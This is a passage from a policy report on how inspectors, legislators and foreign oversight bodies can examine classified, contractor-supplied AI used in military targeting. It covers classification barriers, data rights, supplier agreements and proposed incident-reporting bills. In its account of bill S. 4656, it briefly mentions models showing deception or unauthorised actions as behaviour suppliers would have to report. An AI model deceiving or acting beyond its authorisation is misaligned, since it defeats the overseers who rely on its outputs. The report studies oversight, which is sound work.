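Classified systems also need examiners who understand both machine learning and the classified material. In comments to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, asked whether the intelligence agencies' AI testers were independent auditors with both a clearance and the right technical background. Executive Order 13526 makes it difficult to recruit such people in advance, because agencies must establish a need for access before they start the clearance process. An audit office that finds a qualified specialist may have to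 wait until it has a case for her and then until her background check is finished, and the contractor may replace the model in the meantime.

### A target nomination from three sources

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, software nominates a farm building as a drone workshop with a score of 0.91, above its 0.80 threshold for showing a nomination. The software used a satellite image of vans and a generator, an ally's intercept of a phone call that places an engineer at the address, and a reading from a sensor in a special access programme. An inspector from the Defense inspector general's office, who has a Top Secret clearance, opens the file.

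| Rule | Who can invoke it | What the inspector sees at first | How to see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know | The officials who run the system | This nomination, but not the others from that night | Write the whole night, or a random sample, into the investigation's scope |
| Originator control | The agency that produced the image, if it marked it | Probably the image, because the department holds a copy | Rely on the statute, or ask the agency |
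| Third-party rule | The ally | Perhaps the words "partner reporting" and a date | Obtain the ally's consent |
| Special access | The programme's approving official | A blank, a code word, or no sign that a sensor was involved | Obtain a nomination from someone inside |
| Compilation | An official with classification authority | Everything that the other rules allow, on a secure network only | Publish totals and keep the detail in a classified annex |

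The table omits executive privilege and the state secrets privilege because neither is aimed at the inspector. Executive privilege would matter to a committee that wanted the advice given to the president, and the state secrets privilege would matter to a family that sued.

The gaps can lead an inspector to a wrong conclusion as well as an incomplete one. Suppose the inspector replays the nomination with the image alone and gets a score of 0.45. That is far below the 0.80 threshold, so the inspector could reasonably conclude that the software had malfunctioned or that somebody had forced the nomination through. The score is 0.68 with the image and the intercept, and 0.74 with the image and the sensor. It exceeds 0.80 only with all three, so missing any one source would make a normal nomination look improper.

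Conversely, if the file records only that "special sources" confirmed the target, an inspector who can't see those sources may assume they were reliable. Staff inside the programme could run the replay and give the inspector the scores without the sensor's data, but the inspector would have to trust their work and would still learn that a powerful secret source exists.

The officer who approved the strike may have faced the same barriers. If she had no access to the sensor programme, she saw a score of 0.91 that she couldn't check, and the software probably influenced her much more than it would have influenced a colleague who could read all the evidence. The central office's access record would show whether she had access. The military lawyer's entry in that record is just as useful, because a lawyer who couldn't see why the software chose the building could hardly judge whether it was a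 lawful target.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem a "double black box" and summarises her argument in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The first box is the secrecy that hides national security decisions from outsiders. Congress has few staff and limited expertise to examine these decisions, and judges largely defer to the executive. The second box is the AI itself, because users and even programmers generally can't tell why a system reached its recommendation.

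Deeks expects it to become even harder to find out whether an action was lawful, whether it was wise, who was at fault, and what the justification was. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center describes the book's argument that government lawyers will struggle to trace training data, especially a contractor's. Legislators may not know that an intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they won't know which incidents to investigate.

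Examiners can learn what drove a recommendation by replaying it, without understanding the model's weights. The press explanations of the Minab strike and the Chinese ship incident don't depend on how any model works inside, so secrecy was probably a greater obstacle for outsiders than model opacity in both cases. Deeks's argument about opacity is stronger for insiders, who must often decide in minutes and have no time for a replay.

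Her main remedy is a statute modelled on the rules for covert action. She suggested in a lecture, reported by Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, that it could require the president to sign off on high-risk uses of AI. Patel objects that notification rules are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas AI that supports commanders may run around the clock. The objection is strong for Maven, since a single signature could cover all 13,000 strikes on Iran. Even so, the committees would learn from a signed document that a system exists, which they can't count on now.

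Patel wants more public disclosure, which has a useful precedent. The government has published redacted opinions of the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and outsiders have used them to judge programmes that were secret for years. She also proposed publishing summaries of agencies' inventories of high-impact AI, but the memorandum that required those inventories is no longer in force.

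### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep much of this material from the public. If an enemy learned that a model overlooks launchers parked under solar panels, it would hide its launchers there. A stolen copy of the weights would be worse, because enemy engineers could use it to compute the easiest disguise. Soldiers could die before the model was retrained.

A cleared body presents much less of this risk, but how much less depends on the size of the programme. Twenty inspectors would add 0.02% to Maven's more than 100,000 users, while five would add 10% to a special access programme with 50 members. The risk also goes beyond the number of people with access, because an inspector's report might list every known weakness in one place and so be more valuable to a spy than an ordinary user's account. This is a good reason to guard the report closely, but a weak reason to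 stop inspectors from writing it.

Disclosure can also expose sources. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a former official warned in July 2026 that careless releases risked "getting people killed". The warning came after President Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. It concerned publication rather than access by overseers. An overseer judging influence usually needs to know a report's date, its reliability and whether the staff opened it, but not an agent's name. An inspector who suspects that the source was lying may need to know more, so a rule that overseers may never learn about sources goes too far.

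Concern about allies is a stronger reason than the others to withhold material from cleared overseers. An ally has no say in whom the inspector general hires, and it may worry about leaks from Congress. If it stopped sharing intercepts, staff would have less evidence when they checked targets, and civilians could be harmed. But allies also have reasons to want an investigation, because their own intelligence may have contributed to an unlawful strike. Deeks counts them among the outsiders who can restrain the executive. Many of them should be satisfied if the intelligence-sharing agreement promises that only named and cleared overseers will see the material.

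Finally, commanders who expect scrutiny may become too cautious and reject good recommendations or delay an urgent strike. Showing the records to a cleared body instead of the public doesn't solve this, because that body could damage their careers. The experiment on image concerns gives the worry some support. But caution might also have led someone to look at a recent image of the school in Minab, and fear of criticism isn't a lawful reason to classify anything.

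### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The ban depends on the official's purpose, which is difficult to prove. An official who classifies the record of a mistaken strike because it names a sensor has a lawful reason, even if he is also relieved that the mistake will stay hidden.

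Enforcement of the limits on classification depends mostly on people who already have access. Anyone who lawfully holds a document and believes it is improperly classified may challenge its status, and the agency must provide an impartial reviewer and protect the challenger from retaliation. The challenger can then appeal to a panel of officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the president, and the document stays secret in the meantime. Families and journalists can't use this route, but they can request a declassification review.

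Officials who knowingly or negligently break the ban can face reprimand, suspension without pay or dismissal. Those who leak risk the same penalties and prison. A nervous official will therefore classify when in doubt, although the order requires the opposite. The order also creates no right that a court would enforce.

Inspectors general should use the challenge procedure more, because they are among the few outsiders who lawfully hold the documents. An inspector could formally challenge the markings on the classified February evaluation of Maven if they thought part of it could be public. The ban doesn't help when the department withholds a report without classifying it, for example by calling the investigation unfinished.

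The Department of Defense wants software to help decide what is secret. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. In his memo, Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). An earlier Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports a 180-day deadline for a limited deployment, which would be early April 2027. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original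 classification decisions. In late November Federal News Network reported that the department was rolling it out.

Software that applied the same guide to every page could help overseers. It might classify fewer pages than nervous human reviewers would, and it could record which rule it applied each time, making its decisions easier to challenge. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but also spread mistakes faster. He warned that an enemy might piece together secrets from items released separately. If the tools misjudged 1% of the whole backlog, they would mislabel 1.4 million pages.

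The order allows only authorised people to make original classification decisions, so an official will still have to approve what the software proposes. That official could be in the same position as an officer with a queue of recommended targets. Auditors could measure the software's influence with the same kind of blind-first test.

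## Information held by contractors

Suppose the inspector in the farm-building case has every permission and asks why the software treats parked vans and a generator as signs of a drone workshop. The programme office may not know, because the company that built the model chose the training images and ran the early tests. The department may have bought only the right to use the finished product.

The Department of Defense has had trouble getting information from contractors even when it asked. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, sent suppliers worksheets about topics such as how they measured performance and kept others from manipulating their models. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), cites a 2022 review that found the companies tended to leave out sensitive information, or even basic details of how their algorithms worked.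 The reviewers also found that the department lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

A September 2025 Army memo described a similar problem in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. It listed "critical deficiencies" and blamed the system's "black box" nature, which prevented the Army from controlling what users could do or see. An army that can't control what its users see will probably also struggle to prove what they saw before a strike. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

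### Rights in data and software

How much a supplier must share depends largely on who paid for the work. Under the department's long-standing purchasing rules, the government gets unlimited rights in software and technical data that it paid for entirely, and can show them to anyone. If the government and the company both paid, the government can share them for government purposes. If the company paid, the department can use the material itself but has little freedom to pass it on. An inspector general works inside the department, so this last limit mainly affects the outside experts the office would hire to examine a model.

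The department usually gets fewer rights to commercial software. It normally accepts the licence that the company offers its other customers, and it can't demand technical information that those customers don't get, except about changes that the government paid for. That exception could help an overseer, because if the department paid a company to fine-tune a model on drone images, it should be able to demand the records of the fine-tuning, though not those of the original training.

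The government owns Maven as a programme but uses Palantir's software under licence. Toh and Ayoub report that the department has treated those licences as commercial purchases. They doubt the label fits, since few commercial customers need software that handles classified information.

The department also buys a lot of AI through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The two sides negotiate the terms almost from scratch, so an agreement could give the department better access than a normal contract would. But Toh and Ayoub write that, in practice, companies have more leeway to keep the rights to what they develop with public money.

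Rights to a record are of little use if the company never has to deliver it. A contract could give the department unlimited rights in every test result but list only the software as a deliverable, so the results would stay on the company's servers.

Companies can also claim that information, such as a model's weights, is a trade secret, meaning that it is valuable and they take reasonable steps to keep it confidential. Such a claim mostly prevents publication, because federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from release. A company can't ignore an inspector general's subpoena just because the answer contains trade secrets, though it can ask a court to restrict how examiners handle the material.

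### Audit clauses

Congress wrote most audit rules to catch overcharging. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires companies to certify their cost and pricing data on large contracts that lack enough competition. Commercial purchases and other transaction agreements are exempt, so much of the military's AI falls outside the law. Even where the law applies, the certified data would cover a model's cost but not its error rate.

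GAO has a broader right to company records. Most negotiated contracts let the Comptroller General examine records that directly relate to the contract, and prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally contain a similar clause. GAO can subpoena a company that refuses. But the standard clause doesn't require a company to create records that it wouldn't otherwise keep, so a supplier that never recorded changes to its thresholds could comply fully without giving auditors any record of them. The right normally ends three years after the final payment.

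Auditors also need to know which company to ask. About half of other transactions go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and Toh and Ayoub note that public information sometimes omits some partners. When a reseller sells the software, purchasing records don't always identify the developer.

### Who holds the records on a classified network

A developer that runs a model on its own computers, as with an ordinary chatbot, can log every question and answer. On a classified network, a copy of the model runs on machines the developer usually can't reach. The Department of Defense rates its networks by "impact level". Level 6 handles information up to Secret, and level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

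Anthropic argued in an April 2026 court filing that it has no visibility into its technology, and no "kill switch", once the department has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to play down its control, because the department was accusing it of interfering in military operations, but the claim fits how isolated networks work. Anthropic also said in the filing that the department can test models before deploying them, so the department may have test results that an overseer could request.

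The military may get a model through another company rather than directly from its developer. Scientific American reports that Claude entered classified systems in late 2024 through a Palantir platform. If a strike recommendation came from a model inside such a platform, the evidence would probably be spread among the developer, the platform company and the military.

| Record | Probable holder | Inspector general's likely route |
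|---|---|---|
| Original training data and the developer's own tests | The model's developer | Subpoena |
| Fine-tuning data | The department and whichever company did the work | Access right, then subpoena |
| System prompt, thresholds and connected tools | The platform contractor, and perhaps the programme office | Access right, then subpoena |
| Users' questions and the model's answers | The department, or the contractor that runs the platform for it | Access right, if anyone kept them |
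| Replaced versions of the model | The developer, unless the department kept a copy | A hold on the department's copy, or a subpoena |

An inspector general who uses only the access right would therefore get most of the evidence about what the staff did, but could miss much of the evidence about why the model answered as it did. A subpoena to the developer would have the opposite result.

### What developers can see

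In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed". As the article points out, these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how the military used a model can't know whether a human made the final decision.

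Amodei may have been relying on official statements, such as Hegseth's assurance to senators that "humans make decisions". If so, Amodei's assurance adds no evidence beyond theirs. An overseer should still ask Anthropic which version it supplied and which weaknesses it knew about.

Some developers may see more because their staff work alongside the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a February 2026 contract amendment, obtained through a lawsuit, under which OpenAI would send engineers to help government staff use its system, including at combatant commands such as CENTCOM. These engineers might watch a targeting cell use the model every day, but secrecy rules could prevent them from telling their managers what they saw. They would be valuable witnesses, and the Defense inspector general can compel contractors' staff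 to testify.

### Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use

In May 2025, after press reports about the Israeli military's use of its products in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that two reviews had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people there. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In the same statement, the company acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the Israeli defence ministry does on other providers' cloud services, and the reviews covered neither.

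In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message from the company's president to employees, explains the decision. The investigators had found support for parts of the Guardian's report in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They had not opened the Israeli defense ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith wrote that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" for that reason.

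Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June 2026 with the same factual findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) stresses that nobody had examined the contents of the military data. So Microsoft's investigation could neither confirm nor refute what intelligence sources had told the Guardian, that the unit used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets.

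Microsoft couldn't have examined data on the ministry's own servers or in a competitor's cloud, but it chose not to examine the data in Azure. A law or contract clause requiring it to open the Azure data to an authorised examiner would not have covered the data held elsewhere. Four months after reporting "no evidence", the company found relevant evidence in its own business records, so its first finding was weaker than it sounded.

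Overseers could use contractors' billing records to see how heavily a military unit uses a model. If a targeting cell's account went from 2,000 queries a day to 60,000 on the first day of a war, the records would show the increase, but not which targets the queries were about.

Cutting off a customer can also put the evidence beyond an overseer's reach. Microsoft's report refers to press accounts that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform. An overseer who learns of possible misuse should therefore try to secure the records before the supplier ends the service.

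Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that Microsoft is also changing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Such an employee may know exactly how a military uses a product but be forbidden to tell headquarters.

### The May 2026 network agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would put their AI on its classified level 6 and level 7 networks. SpaceX now includes xAI, the developer of Grok. The press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, reported that 1.3 million people had used the department's unclassified AI platform within five months, but it contained no contract terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell who keeps the models' answers, how the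 companies deliver updates, or whether an inspector may test the models.

The announcement's only condition was that the department would put the systems to "lawful operational use", so the companies seem to have ruled out nothing that the law allows. The department's own lawyers usually decide what the law allows, often in classified advice. A contractual ban on a particular use would give both sides a reason to agree on how to check for it, and checking would produce records that an overseer could read, though a ban without any means of checking would not. Under "lawful operational use", the supplier has little reason to ask how its systems were used.

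Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth and seven of the companies on 6 July. She asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the department used AI at any stage of target selection, how it validated the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information, and how it compared models from different suppliers. Warren (2026) asked the companies what their cleared staff could see of the queries, data and outputs on classified networks, and whether their safety researchers learned of a use before or only after it happened. All answers were due by 20 July, but no reply seems to be public.

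OpenAI was the only company that didn't get a letter. Warren's letter to the others cites contract language that OpenAI released in February, and experts' criticism that the language did little to restrict the military.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms of the July 2025 prototype deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, comes from The Intercept's lawsuit. The government released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to brief the department on how their models performed and to forecast the risks of future ones. The department could give them test datasets and briefings on military missions. These provisions should give officials a general idea of what the models can do, but an examiner can't check a company briefing as they could a test result. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer,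 told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts so far had contained little evidence.

OpenAI's February amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The documents released on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements contain no such section. One may still exist, since The Intercept was still waiting for documents on their classified deployments.

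An overseer also needs the signed version of any contract. One released document called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a military request. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon now describe it as an early draft and say the final contract has no such wording. OpenAI hasn't published the full contract, so outsiders can't check this.

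### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. Neither of Anthropic's conditions covered software that recommends targets to a human, so the company could have secured both without learning anything more about Claude's role in Maven.

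After negotiations failed, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record for these actions as "slim". The ruling left the department free to choose a different supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk.

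In September, the Defense Department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the department deletes its copies of Claude when it switches, investigators could lose the version that was in Maven on 28 February. Anthropic may still have the original weights, but not the settings, prompts and connections that Palantir and the department added. An inspector general who wants to replay any recommendation from the war's first day should put a hold on those files now.

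### Incident reports from suppliers

Two bills would require companies to tell the department when something goes wrong. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4656, would add a reporting clause to every new and existing contract with a supplier of frontier models. Companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report the theft of model weights, attempted infiltration by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data or system prompts. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised actions. The defence secretary would then have seven days to notify the two Armed Services Committees, so Congress would learn of a theft within ten days of its discovery.

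The second bill, which Gillibrand introduced with the Republican senator Jim Banks, covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. It has the same deadlines as the first. It also requires companies to describe who has access to their models' weights and to certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill is mainly meant to protect the department from spies and insider threats.

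Both bills would help an inspector general, who has a right of access to reports in the department's files and wouldn't need a subpoena to get them. But neither bill would have produced much information about the incidents in the spring of 2026. The old database entry for the school in Minab wasn't the result of tampering. The chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship might count as worrying behaviour under S. 4656, but that category covers only behaviour that the company hasn't already disclosed, and every developer warns that chatbots make mistakes. The developer also may not have known about either case.

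Before the companies could help the department learn about bad recommendations, the department would have to tell them when a recommendation turned out to be wrong. The companies could then check whether other customers had seen the same fault and report back. S. 4656 doesn't include such an exchange.

A seven-day reporting deadline could also discourage testing, because a company that must report every worrying behaviour it finds has a reason to look less hard. The bill tries to limit this by having the department publish examples of what to report, but a separate duty to carry out specified tests would work better.

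### Audit rights and powers over suppliers

Toh and Ayoub recommend that the department use its existing authority to negotiate data rights that allow proper auditing and monitoring. For a targeting system, the contract should require the supplier to keep every version it delivers, document each change, and let examiners run their own tests. The best time to negotiate these terms is before signing, while companies are still competing. The department's early decision to leave maintenance of the F-35 fighter to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has made it hard to oversee repairs and control costs.

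A contract clause is of limited use for outside oversight because normally only the department can enforce it, and officials who don't want a system examined could choose not to. A statute could give the rights in the clause directly to inspectors general and GAO, which would also fill a gap in their powers. An inspector general's subpoena covers records and objects, but it doesn't clearly oblige a company to set up an old model and run tests on it.

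S. 4656 would also require that the officer accountable for a high-consequence system have access, as far as technically feasible, to the information needed to understand the basis of its significant recommendations. The provision has no explicit exception for trade secrets, so a company that refused to explain an output might make its own product unusable for targeting.

Suppliers could also set conditions themselves. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, calls for a neutral auditor accepted by both sides to check that a human controls each use of force. Under the proposal, companies asked to accept "all lawful use" would demand the legal memoranda behind it. Targeting models would run only on cloud systems that the company can monitor and suspend.

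A military is unlikely to let a private company watch its operations and switch off its software during a war, and the cloud requirement would fail wherever a unit loses its connection. The neutral auditor is more promising, but under the proposal, the company's internal review board would work under attorney–client privilege to keep its findings from plaintiffs. The privilege might also keep those findings from an inspector general. Lawyers directed Microsoft's reviews too. The privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying business records, so overseers should ask for those instead of the lawyers' conclusions.

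### Would suppliers walk away?

Inspection might deter companies from defence work, but there is little evidence of this among the largest ones. Google left Maven in 2018 because of employee protests, and Anthropic fell out with the department over permitted uses of Claude. Eight companies accepted the May agreements despite the department's public fight with Anthropic, though outsiders don't know how much scrutiny those agreements involve.

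Congress created other transactions, which have lighter rules, in 1989, partly to attract newcomers such as universities. Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money has gone to the traditional large defence contractors, which suggests that lighter rules alone don't bring in many new suppliers.

Small companies have a better case on cost. If documentation and testing cost $2 million, that is 1% of a $200 million agreement but 40% of a $5 million one. The Banks bill avoids this problem with its $100 million threshold, but the threshold would exclude a small company whose model helps choose targets. Overseers would lose less information if the record-keeping duties applied to every targeting system and the government paid small suppliers for the testing.

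Losing trade secrets is a more serious risk, because a copy of the weights could be worth far more to a competitor or a foreign state than the contract is to the company. Each extra copy adds to the risk, and a government office may guard its copy less well than the developer does. Examiners usually don't need their own copy, because they can learn most of what they need about a recommendation by running the model on the network where it already runs. They can also read the supplier's training records under a confidentiality agreement. S. 4656 would have the secretary set procedures to protect trade secrets in incident reports, and a law on inspections could require similar protections.

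## Ways to inspect secret systems without publishing them

Overseers can inspect secret files where they are kept, just as examiners can test a contractor's model where it runs. In several countries, intelligence overseers log into the services' own computers, search the records they choose, and publish a summary. Most of these arrangements exist to control surveillance, so some cover only the intelligence behind a strike, not the decision to carry it out.

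### Norway and the Netherlands: overseers who can search

*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019) uses "direct access" to mean that overseers can log into a service's operational systems and retrieve and analyse datasets they choose. It counted six European bodies with such access, in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The British, Danish and Norwegian overseers used dedicated terminals on the services' premises, while the Swiss could log in from their own offices.

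Norway's parliament, the Storting, appoints the seven-member EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian initials for intelligence, surveillance and security. The Oversight Act lets the committee demand access to the administration's "archives and registers, premises, installations and facilities of all kinds", and its decisions about what to inspect are "binding on the administration". Officials who disagree can enter a reasoned protest in the minutes, and the committee attaches formal protests to its annual report, but it still sees the material. By contrast, the American defence secretary can stop an inspector general and explain afterwards.

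According to the EOS Committee's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the government can't give the committee instructions, but parliament can order it to investigate something. Members can't sit in parliament or have worked for the services, and both members and staff need top-level clearance.

The committee has the least access to military intelligence, which a reviewer of targeting would most need to see. NewsinEnglish.no reported that Eldbjørg Løwer, then the committee's leader, complained that it could not freely search the military intelligence service's systems. She wanted the committee, not the military, to decide what it had to look at. The restriction comes from a 1999 parliamentary decision that lets the service withhold "particularly sensitive information", such as the identities of sources and certain operations abroad. Parliament upheld that decision in 2017 without changing the Act,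 so the committee has less access than the Act provides.

The committee also uses spot checks. In a submission on a new intelligence law, the EOS Committee (2019) said it was working at full capacity, but thought that its right of access alone probably deterred misconduct. Spot checks suit a review of a whole system better than an investigation of one strike. If 1% of 13,000 target files had a serious fault, an inspector who opened 200 at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one file had a serious fault, the chance would be 1.5%.

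The EOS Committee oversees intelligence, surveillance and security work that the public administration carries out, controls or initiates, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2020). Norway's foreign intelligence service belongs to the armed forces, so the committee could examine how the service came to describe a building as a drone workshop, but not a commander's decision to bomb it. The Act also generally excludes activities that concern people living outside Norway, unless there are special reasons to look at them.

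Even so, the committee has considered what happens to intelligence after it leaves the country. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Making international intelligence cooperation accountable* describes a committee report on the risk that information shared with foreign services could contribute to unlawful killings. It points out that the services sharing the information have little or no control over how their partners use it.

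The Dutch oversight committee, the CTIVD, reviews the country's general and military intelligence services. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 requires ministers and the services to give it any information it considers necessary and, on request, "direct access" to the data they process under the Act. In 2016 the CTIVD published a review of the military intelligence service's contribution to targeting. An intelligence overseer can therefore trace a report as far as the target list, but the CTIVD has no authority over the pilots or the commander.

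Vieth and Wetzling expect some of the intelligence services' internal restrictions to remain even when overseers have direct access, because need-to-know rules bind even senior staff. But an overseer who logs in can see that a file exists and ask why it won't open, instead of having to guess its title. Overseers can also make unannounced checks, and staff can't predict which of their files someone will read.

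### Canada: everything except cabinet confidences

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the broadest right of access on paper. The 2019 Act that created it lets it see "any information that is in the possession or under the control of any department", "despite any other Act of Parliament". That includes legal advice, which officials in many countries can refuse to show, so NSIRA could read what a military lawyer wrote about a strike.

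The exception is a "confidence of the Queen's Privy Council for Canada", which means cabinet papers and records of ministers' discussions. It would stop reviewers from seeing records of a cabinet debate about joining a war or about the kinds of target that Canadian forces may attack. It shouldn't affect the decision log of a particular strike, unless officials put the log into a cabinet paper and then argue that the whole paper is a confidence. A law that copied the exception could prevent this by stating that existing records stay open to reviewers even when someone attaches them to a cabinet paper.

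NSIRA may review any department's activity that "relates to national security or intelligence". That wording covers activities of the armed forces, and NSIRA has reviewed how they handle human sources. It probably also covers a military system that recommends targets, though NSIRA doesn't seem to have tested whether it does.

In practice NSIRA mostly depends on departments to find what it asks for. It has complained in its annual reports that it could not independently check whether the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, had shown it everything. A department can also give a wrong answer in good faith. In early 2025, after the Dutch commission on the Hawija bombing had published its findings, the Dutch defence ministry found video of the strike that it had believed lost. An examiner able to search the ministry's systems directly might have found it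 earlier, although a search only finds properly labelled files.

### Britain: access that a minister can refuse

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, all from the British parliament. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, when it asks an intelligence agency for information, the agency's head must either provide it or reply that "the Secretary of State has decided that it should not be disclosed". A minister can refuse sensitive information, such as details of sources, methods and operations, on national security grounds. A minister can also refuse anything they would properly withhold from an ordinary parliamentary committee, for reasons that aren't limited to national security. The Act gives the committee no right to appeal to a court.

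The committee's remit centres on the three main intelligence agencies. A memorandum agreed with the prime minister extends it to some other intelligence work, including that of the Ministry of Defence. The committee can usually examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that it is over and is of significant national interest.

The committee's 2017 report on the killing of Reyaad Khan shows the effect of these limits. Khan was a British member of Islamic State who died in a British drone strike in Syria in August 2015. The committee read the intelligence about the threat he posed, but the government refused to show it the submissions that officials had made to ministers. It could therefore judge the evidence against Khan, but not how ministers had weighed it before the strike. The equivalent for an AI-assisted strike would be seeing the system's inputs but no record of what the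 humans did with its recommendation.

The following table applies the four statutes to a hypothetical strike by each country's own forces. No court has ruled on such a case, so the entries are interpretations.

| Overseer | Intelligence behind the target | Decision log of the strike | Military lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's EOS Committee | Yes, unless the service treats it as particularly sensitive | Only the intelligence service's own entries | Probably not |
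| The Dutch CTIVD | Yes | Only the military intelligence service's entries | Probably not |
| Canada's NSIRA | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | If ministers agree | Probably not | Probably not |

### Documents that stay on the premises

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that armed forces use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a border agency and an army use the same image-recognition product, the exclusion covers only the army's use. A civilian regulator could therefore examine the border agency's version and find faults that the military version may share.

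A defence ministry could copy the Act's method for police and border systems. Article 78(3) covers the high-risk AI that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop for themselves. The technical documentation for these systems "shall remain within the premises of those authorities". The regulator must be able, on request, to "immediately access the documentation or obtain a copy thereof", and only staff with the right security clearance may read it. The documentation includes the system's design, training data, test results, known limitations and changes, which is most of what an examiner needs to know about a model.

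The procedure protects secrets without giving the authority a veto, but it covers only documents, not the working system. A regulator can read that a model performed well in tests without learning how officers use it. The rule that papers stay on the premises applies only when the authority developed the system, so when a company supplies it, the company holds the documentation. Regulators have had little practice with the procedure, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027.

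### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The United States has let an outside body into its nuclear weapons plants since 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has up to five members and its own technical staff, some of whom work at the sites. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject each one in writing, and the exchange goes into the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The board can't order anything to stop, and it oversees safety at the facilities, not the use of weapons.

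The original statute promised the board "ready access to such facilities, personnel, and information as the Board considers necessary". The last four words mattered most because they let the board judge what it needed. In May 2018, the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which set rules for how its staff and contractors dealt with the board. The order treated "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond a site's boundary, which left out the workers. It also exempted many lower-hazard facilities, allowed staff to withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and routed requests through designated officials. Staff and contractors now had grounds to refuse the board's requests, although the statute hadn't changed.

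About 19 months later, Congress responded in the defence act for 2020. It replaced "ready" access with "prompt and unfettered access", applied that access "without regard to the hazard or risk category" of a facility, and made clear that the board's work covers the health of employees and contractors. The department then rewrote its order.

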